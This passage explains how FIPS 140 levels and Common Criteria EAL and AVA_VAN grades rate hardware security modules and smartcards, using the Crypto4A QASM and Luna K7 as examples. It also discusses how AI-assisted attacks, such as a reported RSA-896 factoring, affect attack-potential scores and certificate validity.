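To test the operating system at Level 2, the laboratory configures its access controls and starts a cryptographic process. While the process runs, the tester tries to read, change or execute data with and without the necessary permission. For physical security, NIST gives the example of checking whether someone can remove a tamper-resistant sticker without leaving evidence.

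At all four levels, laboratories also check publicly known vulnerabilities. The vendor lists every entry associated with the module in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software and hardware flaws. For each entry, the vendor either shows that it is irrelevant to security or explains how the module deals with it, and the tester checks the explanation.

These procedures should give fairly consistent results, because laboratories start from the same list and must document each step. However, many of the tests only confirm that a document contains the right information. For split keys, for example, Schaffer's additional tests concern the vendor's documents and the reasoning in them.

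The details also change more often than the standard. NIST interprets the requirements in a separate Implementation Guidance document, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists ten updates in 2024, some purely editorial. An update in September 2025 added guidance on reusing evidence from physical security tests. Two modules with the same level may therefore have passed slightly different tests if laboratories examined them at different times.

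### Side-channel attacks at Levels 3 and 4

As written, FIPS 140 requires a vendor who claims side-channel defences at Levels 1 and 2 to document them and show that they are effective. At Levels 3 and 4, the laboratory also has to test them.

Such a test needs agreed metrics, for example how many measurements the laboratory should take and what result counts as a failure. ISO/IEC 17825 (ISO/IEC, 2024) specifies metrics for both levels. The laboratory measures at the module's boundary, using the inputs and outputs available there, so it does not open an HSM and place a probe on the chip.

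But the CMVP can replace ISO's metrics with its own, and it has not finished doing so. NIST first published a document for this purpose, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020), in March 2020. It released a draft revision in August 2021 (Schaffer, 2021), but in January 2025 it added a note that it "continues to develop" the publication. NIST still listed the revision as a draft in November 2025.

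Some Level 3 modules get certificates without any side-channel testing. The Luna K7 and the QASM are both Level 3 HSMs from established vendors, and both have "N/A" for non-invasive security. Other vendors may have claimed these defences, but buyers should not infer side-channel resistance from an overall Level 3 rating. The same applies to Level 4, because the CMVP has not finished its metrics for that level either, and vendors can also mark the area "N/A".

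### Reading a security policy: the Crypto4A QASM

The QASM's security policy is 222 pages long, and much of it is tables of algorithms and keys. It lists the module's level in each area near the beginning. The table below adds some details from the rest of the document.

| Area | Level | What the policy describes |
|---|---|---|
| Module specification | 3 | Hardware version 1.1 with firmware 5.0.1.158, inside an aluminium housing |
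| Interfaces | 3 | One connector carrying data, commands, status signals and power |
| Roles, services and authentication | 3 | Owner, Security Officer and Access User, who authenticate with digital signatures |
| Software/firmware security | 3 | Integrity checks at start-up and signed updates |
| Operational environment | N/A | A limited environment that accepts only controlled firmware updates |
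| Physical security | 3 | Two tamper labels, intrusion detection, and temperature and voltage sensors |
| Non-invasive security | N/A | No claim |
| Sensitive security parameters | 3 | Secret keys enter and leave only in encrypted form |
| Self-tests | 3 | Tests at start-up, under certain conditions and periodically |
| Life-cycle assurance | 3 | Instructions for installation, administration and end of life |
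| Mitigation of other attacks | N/A | No claim |
| **Overall** | **3** | |

Eight of the eleven areas are rated Level 3 and three do not apply, so the overall level is 3. The policy also tells operators how to check that they have the validated product by running a command that displays the hardware version, firmware version and mode. If the mode is "STANDARD" instead of "FIPS", or a version number differs, the module does not count as validated.

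**Authentication.** The policy calculates the chance that an attacker could guess a valid signature. For the weakest signature keys it accepts, one guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2¹¹². The module can process at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts per minute, so the chance of success within a minute is at most

2¹⁶ × 2⁻¹¹² = 2⁻⁹⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹.

This is far below the policy's objective, apparently 1 in 100,000 (printed as "1/100,00"). The calculation covers only guessing, not theft of the signing key from an operator's computer.

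**Temperature and voltage.** Crypto4A chose sensors rather than laboratory testing. The module shuts down when the temperature reaches −10 °C or 70 °C, or when its main supply voltage reaches 10.8 or 14 volts. The policy gives separate limits of 2.5 and 5.8 volts for the anti-tamper processors ("ATP"). In all these cases, the module shuts down instead of explicitly erasing its keys, as the standard allows.

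**Tamper response.** When the module detects an intrusion, it erases four 256-bit keys (128 bytes) and restarts. This is enough because the erased keys protect a hierarchy of other keys, which encrypt everything else in storage. One of the four also decrypts the firmware, so the normal firmware can no longer start. Erasing 128 bytes is much faster than overwriting the whole memory, which matters when an attacker is already inside the case. The encrypted data remain in the module, but nobody can read them without breaking the encryption.

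An operator can also erase the users' keys by holding down the power button and a recessed button on the front of the appliance for five seconds. This is useful in an emergency, but it also lets anyone who can reach the appliance destroy the keys without being able to read them. Customers therefore need backups and a locked room even with a tamper-responding HSM.

Crypto4A applies the module's two tamper labels before shipping. Under the policy, the crypto officer checks them "as needed", with no set schedule. If the officer never checks them, the labels contribute little, and the customer depends on the module's sensors.

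The policy's firmware checks are harder to reconcile with atsec's summary, which lists only digital signatures as acceptable for integrity tests at Level 3. At start-up, the QASM checks its first bootloader with CRC-32, a checksum meant for accidental errors, and its main firmware with AES-GMAC, which uses a secret key. The CMVP accepted this design, so the summary probably leaves out exceptions for firmware inside a hardware module. The QASM does verify two digital signatures before it loads a firmware update.

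### The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790

ISO and IEC published a third edition of the standard in February 2025. It keeps the four levels and eleven areas, but rearranges and rewords the requirements, adds new ones and removes some redundant ones. The annexes on algorithms, key establishment and authentication have a new structure and include examples of limits on how quickly someone can repeat login attempts. A new Annex G covers secure development, manufacturing and operation.

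The new edition also defines attestation, which lets someone outside the module verify its identity and other characteristics. A module that supports it produces a record that can include its configuration settings and measurements of its hardware, software and firmware, such as hash values (short fingerprints of the code). A customer could use this record to check remotely that an HSM is running the expected firmware, instead of relying on the version number it displays.

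NIST had not adopted the 2025 edition when it last updated its list of standards in November 2025. The list still names the 2012 edition with its 2015 corrections, and so do Schaffer's test requirements. FIPS 140-3 itself is less clear, because it names the 2012 edition but adds that the latest edition applies. Read literally, this would have brought the new requirements into force automatically, but vendors and laboratories have to follow the CMVP's test documents, which specify the 2012 edition.

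Adopting the new edition would not necessarily lead to side-channel testing either. Its Annex F now includes ISO/IEC 17825, so the international standard has metrics for Levels 3 and 4. But the CMVP may replace the whole annex, as it did with the 2012 version, and vendors could still leave out side-channel testing unless the rules required it.

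## How the two kinds of grade differ

A FIPS 140 level, an EAL and an AVA_VAN grade rate different things, though buyers often treat them as versions of the same score.

| Question | Grade | What the grade leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which protections does the product contain? | FIPS 140 level | How much effort it takes to defeat them |
| How thoroughly did evaluators examine it? | EAL | Which protections the developer claimed |
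| How strong an attacker does it withstand? | AVA_VAN grade | Attacks that the security target assumes away |

The two kinds of grade overlap a little. FIPS 140 laboratories also test the protections, and a higher AVA_VAN grade requires a more thorough search for vulnerabilities. The EUCC regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex, 2025) defines an AVA_VAN level by "the degree of cybersecurity evaluation activities carried out" to determine a product's resistance.

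The Common Criteria have no grade for the protections themselves. The developer lists them in the security target, so one EAL4 product may erase its keys when someone opens it while another has no physical protection.

### EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5

Each EAL combines requirements for design documents, user guidance, the developer's working practices, testing and vulnerability analysis. The Common Criteria number the requirements within each family, and a higher number is more demanding. These are five of the families:

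| Family | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Product design (ADV_TDS) | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Source code or hardware design (ADV_IMP) | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

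Only AVA_VAN determines which attackers the product has to withstand. An EAL7 product has to withstand the same attackers as an EAL6 product, but its developer has to supply a more rigorous specification and design.

A developer can augment an EAL by adding a requirement or substituting a higher one from the same family, but must justify the change and cannot remove a requirement. "EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5" means EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 in place of AVA_VAN.3. EAL4 is a natural starting point because evaluators at AVA_VAN.5 need the source code or hardware design, and EAL4 is the lowest level at which the developer must provide it.

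Ranking products by EAL alone can put them in the wrong order of resistance to attack. Plain EAL5 includes only AVA_VAN.4, so a product can pass at that level even if an attack rated 20 points in the CEM's general table would defeat it. An EAL4 product with AVA_VAN.5 must resist that attack. The EAL5 evaluators get a more rigorous description of the design, which may help them find mistakes in it, but they do not have to show that the product resists equally strong attackers.

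### Attack-based and specification-based evaluation

The Common Criteria now support two ways of evaluating a product. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a technical report on the changes in the 2022 edition, calls them the attack-based and specification-based approaches.

In an **attack-based** evaluation, the evaluators work like an attacker with limited time. They study the product, its documents and published research, form hypotheses about flaws, and write a plan to test whether the flaws exist and are exploitable. The plan depends on the product, since a program written in C, for example, tends to have different vulnerabilities from one written in Python. The developer cannot know all the tests in advance. This approach normally uses EALs and allows the security target to go beyond the protection profile.

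In a specification-based evaluation, the people who write the protection profile also set the tests and pass criteria before any product reaches a laboratory. The security target must conform exactly to the profile, and usually has no EAL. The evaluators run these tests instead of devising penetration tests for the particular product, and ideally their verdict requires no interpretation.

The specification-based approach was in use before the 2022 edition of the standard formalized it. atsec's *CC:2022 & CEM:2022* (2023) gives 31 December 2026 as the last day for starting an exact-conformance evaluation under version 3.1. Other new evaluations had to switch to the 2022 edition by mid-2024.

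The best argument for fixed tests is that they make results comparable. Two laboratories that follow the same detailed steps should reach the same verdict, which is far from certain when each devises and scores its own attacks. Buyers can compare products more easily because developers can't claim extra features for them. Fixed tests should also be cheaper, since laboratories don't have to plan a new investigation for each product and developers can try the tests beforehand.

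The argument for the attack-based approach is that the Common Criteria measure a product's resistance by the easiest attack on it, and a fixed list may omit that attack because it contains only those its writers thought of. ISO/IEC accept that evaluators who use such a list may miss newly relevant attacks. Skilled evaluators who are free to investigate something odd in the design have a better chance of finding them.

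Fixed tests seem better for products such as network routers, which organisations buy in large numbers from competing makers and which need frequent updates. The attack-based approach gives more relevant evidence for an HSM that holds a valuable signing key for years, because a single attack missing from the fixed tests could be enough to compromise the key. However, the attack-based approach also depends more on the laboratory. The EUCC has a separate document for laboratories that evaluate HSMs and similar devices, ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023).

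### American and European practice

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US Common Criteria scheme, certifies products only against protection profiles it has approved, and requires exact conformance. It also helps write profiles, such as DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025), which it developed with Google, Samsung, two laboratories and the British scheme. A dedicated security component stores and uses keys inside a larger device, and its vendor can reuse one evaluation for every device that contains it.

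The profile lists hardware attacks among the threats and requires the component to resist physical tampering and keep protecting data when an attacker deliberately causes faults. But it requires only AVA_VAN.1, which means ruling out attacks rated below 10 points in the general table. A certificate under this profile therefore shows that the component has physical protections, but gives little assurance that they would stop a skilled attacker.

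AVA_VAN.1 understates the amount of testing, because a supporting document prescribes further evaluation activities specific to this type of component. US agencies also require FIPS 140 validation for cryptography, so they do not rely on the Common Criteria certificate alone. But under exact conformance, a developer who wants to demonstrate more cannot add AVA_VAN.5 to the same evaluation and needs a separate one.

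European rules on similar hardware are much more demanding. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026) describes a draft European standard, with requirements at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, for tamper-resistant chips such as those in identity and payment cards. The EU's rules for digital identity wallets, reproduced by Lexaris, call for the device that protects the wallet's keys to meet EAL4 and undergo a vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5.

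The EUCC has two assurance levels. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU based these levels on AVA_VAN rather than the EALs because the five AVA_VAN grades contain the main elements needed to analyse vulnerabilities. Developers cannot assess their own products at either level. According to another recital, reproduced by Europalov, this is to achieve a high level of trust in certified products.

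"High" is a misleading name for such a wide range because it is easy to confuse with High attack potential, which only AVA_VAN.5 products have to withstand. The EU's Cybersecurity Act associates the "high" level with state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. However, a product can qualify for a "high" certificate even if the easiest attack on it takes one proficient person two months, with specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access. That attack scores 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 points in the general table, just enough for AVA_VAN.3. Buyers who expect strong attackers should ask for the AVA_VAN grade as well.

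### How far countries recognise one another's certificates

In 2022, ISO/IEC counted two international arrangements for recognising Common Criteria certificates. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) has about thirty member countries around the world, including the United States. The SOG-IS agreement is between European countries.

Since 2014, CCRA members have generally had to recognise certificates only up to EAL2, plus any requirements for handling reported flaws. The limit rises to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which an international group develops under CCRA rules. SOG-IS extends recognition to EAL4 for products in general, and to EAL7 for smartcards and security boxes certified by schemes qualified in those fields. An EUCC certificate is valid throughout the European Union.

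These limits greatly affect HSMs. Singapore's scheme certified Entrust's nShield 5s at EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5 and ALC_FLR.2, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. The evaluation followed EN 419221-5, the European HSM profile also used for the Luna K7. The profile's record in sec-certs' *Protection profiles for TSP Cryptographic modules* shows that it is not collaborative. Other CCRA members therefore have to recognise the certificate only up to EAL2, though they can choose to accept the rest. EAL2 includes AVA_VAN.2, which covers resistance only to attackers with Basic potential.

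The Common Criteria arrangements do not cover FIPS 140, and a Common Criteria certificate at any grade does not replace a FIPS 140 validation.

### Converting a FIPS level into an attack potential

An attack potential rating cannot be derived from a FIPS 140 level, so Level 3 should not be assumed to correspond to AVA_VAN.4. The Level 3 requirements do make some attacks harder, such as opening a cover to reach the keys. But FIPS 140 does not set a minimum difficulty for every possible attack, and the attack potential rating depends on the easiest attack.

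A FIPS 140 level can leave out resistance to side-channel attacks. Suppose two HSMs are both Level 3 overall and list non-invasive security as "N/A". The first has no defence against power analysis, and a proficient attacker with a cheap oscilloscope can work out the attack in a day and repeat it in under an hour. The second has the countermeasures assumed in Thiebeauld's example. The table below uses ENISA's points for security boxes, with identification first and exploitation second.

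| Factor | Undefended HSM | HSM with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 + 0 | 3 + 2 |
| Expertise | 1 + 1 | 2 + 1 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 + 0 | 3 + 0 |
| Samples | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 3 + 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 + 1 | 0 + 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **27** |
| **Highest grade** | **None** | **AVA_VAN.4** |

The two devices could have identical FIPS 140 ratings even though one would fail every AVA_VAN grade and the other would meet AVA_VAN.4. Their AVA_VAN results might still differ if both were rated at Level 4.

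A high AVA_VAN grade doesn't imply a high FIPS 140 level either. The signing software that the Warsaw laboratory tested had to meet AVA_VAN.5, but a software-only module cannot get an overall FIPS 140 rating above Level 2. Such a product could therefore have the highest AVA_VAN grade and still rank below a Level 3 HSM that can be broken by a much cheaper attack.

Evidence from one scheme can still be useful in the other. In the webinar *CRA standards unlocked cybersecurity requirements for hardware devices with security boxes*, Loiseaux (2026) proposed converting evidence from other security frameworks into sets of EUCC requirements. Converting evidence is more promising than converting grades. A FIPS 140 test report can show that a tamper sensor works, which saves Common Criteria evaluators some effort, but they still have to find out how hard the sensor is to bypass.

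### What each certificate adds for an HSM

EN 419221-5 already combines the two schemes in this way. Its physical requirements follow ISO/IEC 19790, as ENISA notes, but an AVA_VAN grade was still needed to specify the attacker. The draft that the French agency ANSSI certified in December 2016 required EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5. A maintenance report, ANSSI (2020), later linked that certificate to the published 2018 version.

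The Luna K7, which holds both certificates, shows how the evaluations complement each other.

| | FIPS 140-3, overall Level 3 | EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5 and ALC_FLR.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users and roles | The laboratory tests authentication and access against fixed requirements | Evaluators look for ways in which the card's own users could abuse it |
| Physical tampering | The laboratory tests the enclosure and tamper response | The developer tests the tamper protections, but evaluators do not attack them |
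| Vulnerabilities | The vendor accounts for publicly known flaws, and the laboratory checks the explanations | Evaluators also look for new flaws, using the design and source code |
| Side-channel attacks beside the card | No claim | Outside the evaluation |
| Flaws found later | No equivalent to ALC_FLR.2 in the level | The developer needs procedures for receiving and handling reports |

The Common Criteria certificate adds the most assurance against someone who can send commands to the card, such as a dishonest user or an attacker who has taken over the server. The FIPS 140 certificate adds an independent check of the physical protections.

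The two certificates together do not show that the card's physical protections withstand attackers with High potential, because neither laboratory scored a physical attack on them. Thales therefore advises customers to keep the HSM in a dedicated area, such as a secure data centre, where only vetted staff can enter and the operator monitors and audits their visits.

The same AVA_VAN grade can mean different things under different profiles. CEN (2016), a specification for modules that sign certificates, requires AVA_VAN.5, as EN 419221-5 does, but is intended for places with a high risk of direct physical attack. It also rules out backing up or exporting the private signing keys, which removes one route for stealing them but means the keys are lost if the module fails. For an HSM in a building that the operator cannot fully control, a certificate under this profile would be more relevant than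 one under EN 419221-5.

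## How ratings change as attacks get easier

An attack potential score describes the effort an attack takes at the time of the evaluation. In the following years, researchers publish better methods, equipment gets cheaper, and software automates work that used to need a specialist. The product becomes easier to break, but its certificate still shows the same grade. Certification schemes therefore update the scoring rules for new evaluations and limit how long an old result counts.

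### Points for inventing an attack

When a laboratory develops a new type of attack on a smartcard, the identification score includes the time and expertise spent inventing it. ENISA allows these points only until a date set by the certification body and then harmonised across the EUCC. After that date, evaluators score only the effort of applying the attack to the next product.

For example, an expert with critical information might need more than a month to invent an attack. Once the attack is established, a proficient person could adapt it to a similar card in less than a week. Repeating either the original or the adapted attack from its script would take a proficient person up to a month.

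| Smartcard table | New attack | Established attack |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: knowledge | 6 | 6 |
| Identification: equipment | 3 | 3 |
| Exploitation | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **31** | **25** |
| **Highest grade** | **AVA_VAN.5** | **AVA_VAN.4** |

Two cards with identical defences can therefore get different grades if laboratories evaluate one before the date and the other after it. The older card keeps AVA_VAN.5 until its certificate expires or someone reviews it, so a buyer comparing the two should look at the dates as well as the grades.

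The expertise an attack requires can also fall over time. Under ENISA's definitions, an expert can implement a newly published attack from a research paper or redesign a complex attack for a new target. A proficient attacker follows existing procedures and adjusts settings as the user manual describes. An attack can therefore require an expert when it is first published, but only a proficient attacker once a company sells a test bench with instructions.

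Laboratories often have attack procedures long before anyone else does. ENISA tells them to rate the difficulty for someone outside the laboratory, so a private tool that makes an attack easy for the evaluators does not by itself lower the product's score.

### Cheaper tools

ENISA expects to revise its lists of equipment as computing power grows, prices fall and new tools appear. The current list classes high-end graphics cards (GPUs) as standard equipment, along with software for static code analysis and fuzzing (feeding a program malformed inputs to make it fail). When a tool moves from specialised to standard, an attack that needs it in both phases loses 4 points in the smartcard table. It also loses 4 in the CEM's general table, where standard equipment scores 0.

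Custom software is harder to classify. If the attacker has to write complex analysis software that nobody sells, evaluators can rate it as bespoke equipment or count the time and expertise needed to write it. They cannot count the software again in exploitation, because the second attacker receives it with the script.

### Expiry and reassessment

EUCC certificates are valid for at most five years, unless the national authority approves a longer period. The Luna K7's Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 certificates also run for five years. Five years is a long time for a grade that depends on the state of the art, and the expiry date doesn't depend on how quickly attacks improve.

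The EUCC regulation also lets a certificate's holder request a reassessment of an unchanged product to confirm that it still resists current attacks. Normally the same laboratory does the work, reuses the earlier results that still apply and concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. The certification body can then confirm, replace or withdraw the certificate.

Reusing earlier results makes reassessment affordable, but the laboratory has to judge correctly which results still apply. One week of penetration testing, as in the Luna K7's renewal, may be enough if neither the card nor the known attacks have changed much, but it would be too little if new tools had made many of the original tests obsolete.

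Developers also have little commercial reason to request an early reassessment. If the product passes, it keeps the grade it already had, and if it fails, it may lose its certificate.

### Patches

A certificate covers an exact version of a product, so installing a security patch can leave the product uncertified. Customers may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer version that is not yet certified.

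The EUCC lets developers have their patching process evaluated along with the product. They can then use it to patch code outside the target of evaluation, make minor changes defined in advance, and fix confirmed vulnerabilities with critical effects on security. The last case matters most because customers would otherwise have to wait for a new evaluation while the flaw is most dangerous. Under FIPS 140, the CMVP can add a new version to an existing certificate, as it did with the Luna K7's firmware 7.8.5.

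Patches help only if the product can receive them. A fall in attack potential is therefore more serious for a smartcard, which the issuer may have to replace, than for a phone that gets regular patches. Even on a phone, a patch cannot repair a weakness built into the chip.

### What AI does to the score

AI can shorten the time it takes to find and develop an attack, and it can let less skilled people do the work. For example, using the categories in the CEM's general table, an attack might take an expert three months and require restricted information, specialised equipment and less than a day's access to the product. With AI, a proficient person might do the same in two weeks.

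| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 | 2 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **24** | **13** |
| **Attack potential required** | **High** | **Enhanced-Basic** |
| **Highest grade the product meets** | **AVA_VAN.4** | **AVA_VAN.2** |

The reductions in time and skill are assumed rather than measured. Time accounts for 8 of the 11 points lost. If AI shortened the work but an expert still had to do it, the total would be 16 and the product would meet AVA_VAN.3. If a proficient person could do it but still needed three months, the total would be 21 and the product would still meet AVA_VAN.4.

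The smartcard table is less sensitive to the same change. The identification score would lose 5 points in total instead of 11, with 2 for time and 3 for expertise. The exploitation score might not change at all, because the second attacker already has a script.

The score can also stay the same for years while attacks get faster, then fall quickly. If AI shortens an expert's attack from seven years to seven months, with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access, the score stays at 25 and the product still passes AVA_VAN.5. If the time then falls to three months, the score drops to 16, which is enough only for AVA_VAN.3.

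A product's margin above the pass mark therefore matters more now, but buyers cannot check it. A product that loses 11 points keeps AVA_VAN.5 only if its easiest attack originally scored at least 36.

### What AI leaves alone

AI does not directly give an attacker secret documents, copies of the product or a focused ion beam. In the general table, these three factors can contribute at most 11 + 10 + 9 = 30 points. If AI reduced the scores for time and expertise to zero, a successful attack could still reach the 25 points needed for AVA_VAN.5, but only with very high scores for the other factors. For example, critical information, a hundred copies of the product and specialised equipment would total exactly 25 points (11 + 10 + 4).

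Of the points for time, skill and knowledge, those for knowledge are the most likely to shrink, since AI may help an attacker reconstruct a secret design by reverse engineering. Without all three, no successful attack could score more than 19, so any product that someone managed to break would fail AVA_VAN.4. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the top grades depend on these factors.

Physical attacks should be harder for AI to speed up than software attacks. According to ENISA, an attacker who uses light to disturb a chip has to find a suitable beam diameter, light frequency and energy, the right place on the chip and the right moment for the flash. AI might choose the next combination better than a person would, but each attempt still requires flashing light at a physical chip, and some cards disable themselves when they detect an attack. AI that analyses code can test ideas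 on many computers at once without using up any samples.

Evaluators also have to decide how to rate the AI itself. ENISA's definition of equipment includes cloud and online services, but its list of tools has no entry for AI models. A subscription under €10,000 would count as standard equipment based on its price. A powerful unreleased model fits the definition of bespoke equipment better because its distribution is controlled.

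If the attack in the example needed an unreleased model, equipment would score 7 points instead of 4, for a total of 16. Once a comparable model went on sale, the total would fall to 13 and the product would lose another grade, although neither the product nor the attack had changed.

### Factoring RSA-896

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption and signatures. The security of RSA, a widely used method for both, depends on how hard it is to factor a large number into two primes. Researchers measure progress in factoring on a set of published challenge numbers.

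The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number, with the company's AI model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both 135-digit factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which corresponds to roughly

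30 × 365 ÷ 10 ≈ 1,100 GPUs

running at once. AI therefore helped with the programming, while the computation still needed a large amount of hardware.

In the general table, an attack that takes ten days scores 2 points for time. If evaluators rated 1,100 GPUs as bespoke equipment because of their cost (7 points) and the work needed an expert (6 points), the total would be 15. If a proficient programmer (3 points) could do the work with Claude's help, the total would be 12. An attacker with only 100 GPUs would need about 110 days, which scores 13 points for time instead of 2. The example is artificial, because FIPS 140 does not allow modules to sign with RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits.

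The result does not threaten keys of that length. The blog post *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is as strong as a 74-bit key for ordinary symmetric encryption. NIST rates 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits. Breaking it in the same way would take about

2¹¹²⁻⁷⁴ = 2³⁸ ≈ 275 billion

times as much work. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also places RSA-2048 out of reach of classical, meaning non-quantum, computers. Better programming makes little difference to a gap of this size. A better mathematical method could.

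### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards (algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers).

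The two companies do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US government bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had similarly found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

Neither statement names the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have inferred. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advises people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspects a classical attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The methods and the resources they require have not been published, so nobody outside the group that knows the details can estimate an attack potential.

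The disclosure matters for certified products because neither scheme tests whether an algorithm is sound. Unlike a flaw in a particular chip, which affects only that product and related ones, a weakness in an approved algorithm affects every product that uses it, whatever its grade.

Updating the algorithm may not be easy either. NSA (2026) warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components a device uses to check its software, can be difficult to change after purchase. Some devices may need replacing. If the signature algorithm fails, an attacker could forge an update that an HSM accepts as signed firmware, using the same mechanism that was meant to deliver the repair.

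A third set of results, which is public, concerns lattices, the mathematical basis of several post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The attack needs vastly more computation against the current NIST standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. It still matters in theory because it means that scaling up these standards would add less security than experts had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack.

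These results are strong evidence that AI can now do expert mathematical work, but weaker evidence about attacks on a particular smartcard or HSM, where someone has to obtain samples, take measurements and deal with countermeasures. The assumed reduction from three months to two weeks may be too large for a laser attack and too small for a search through source code.

### How certification bodies have responded

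GlobalPlatform's attack experts have put AI on their agenda but have not yet decided how to score it. O'Donoghue places "Agentic AI (new topic)" under time in the group's list of what an attacker needs to find and exploit a software vulnerability. AI agents plan and carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Listing them under time makes sense for a search that can run day and night, but an agent that adapts an attack to a new target also replaces expertise. If the new method adjusts only the points for time, it will overstate the difficulty of such attacks.

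Another question on the same list is whether evaluators should treat reverse engineering as part of the time an attack takes, instead of giving separate points for knowledge of the product. This would account for attackers with AI better than the present rules do. A developer would get credit for a design that takes a long time to reconstruct, and would lose that credit as reconstruction became faster.

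Germany's certification body, the BSI, has guidelines for evaluating resistance to side-channel attacks that use machine learning. In such an attack, a neural network learns how a device's signals vary with the key. This use of AI is narrower than an agent that plans the whole attack, and it fits the existing rating method more easily because a laboratory can run the attack, count the measurements it needed and score it like any other.

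For FIPS 140, the main response is to change the approved algorithms. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October before the disclosures, sets out NIST's approach to replacing algorithms that quantum computers could break. On 3 December, according to Soghoian, NIST promised a revised, faster timetable. Modules may then lose their active status because of an algorithm, as the Luna K7's earlier validation did.

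### Whether defenders gain as much

Developers and evaluators can use the same AI tools as attackers. At the higher grades, evaluators can also use them to look for flaws in source code and open samples, which most attackers lack, before the product goes on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argue that testing their models on cryptography finds weaknesses early and gives defenders time to act. The lattice research supports this argument, since some of its results strengthened the case for one family of post-quantum methods.

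Confidentiality rules may prevent laboratories from making full use of these advantages. ENISA expects evaluators to review the most closely guarded design information on the developer's premises, and developers must not share it with other organisations without consulting the certification body. A laboratory therefore probably could not upload such a design to a commercial AI service. It would need a model that runs inside the protected site, which may be weaker than the best model available to an attacker, although the attacker would not have the design.

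Timing is a more serious problem, because a laboratory that evaluates a chip in 2026 can use only the tools available then, while someone who attacks the same chip in 2030 can also use everything developed since. Better evaluation tools improve the next generation of products, and patches can bring some of those improvements to existing ones. If a card or chip can't be patched, evaluators can only use the better tools to find out sooner that it needs replacing.

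Reassessing products more often would reduce the delay, especially if certification bodies required it after a large improvement in attack tools instead of waiting for the developer to request it. In the meantime, buyers can ask when a laboratory last repeated the vulnerability analysis, and whether the laboratory assumed an attacker with current AI tools.

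## Certified products that were broken

Researchers have extracted secrets from many products that had passed a security evaluation. A break discredits the grade only if the attack was in scope and easier than the grade allows, which means the evaluators missed it. An attack is out of scope if it used a part of the product outside the certified boundary or violated an assumption in the security target. If an attack takes more effort than the grade covers, the certificate was correct.

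The scheme is clearly at fault only when its evaluation missed an attack, although a buyer who loses a key to an out-of-scope attack may not care about the difference. "Fairly rated" applies only to the Common Criteria, because a FIPS 140 level doesn't specify how much effort an attack must take.

| Product | Approval | Access needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bank PIN terminals (2008) | Visa approval for both, Common Criteria evaluation for one | Minutes with the terminal | Missed |
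| Encrypted USB drives (2010) | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | Possession of the drive | Out of scope, though disputable |
| Infineon chips, ROCA (2017) | Common Criteria, high attack potential | None, only the public key | Missed |
| STMicroelectronics security chip, TPM-Fail (2019) | Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 | Software on the same computer | Missed |
| HSM attacked by Ledger Donjon (2019) | Manufacturer not named | Ability to send commands | Unclear |
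| Infineon chips, EUCLEAK (2024) | Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 | Minutes beside the opened device | Missed at AVA_VAN.5, borderline at AVA_VAN.4 |

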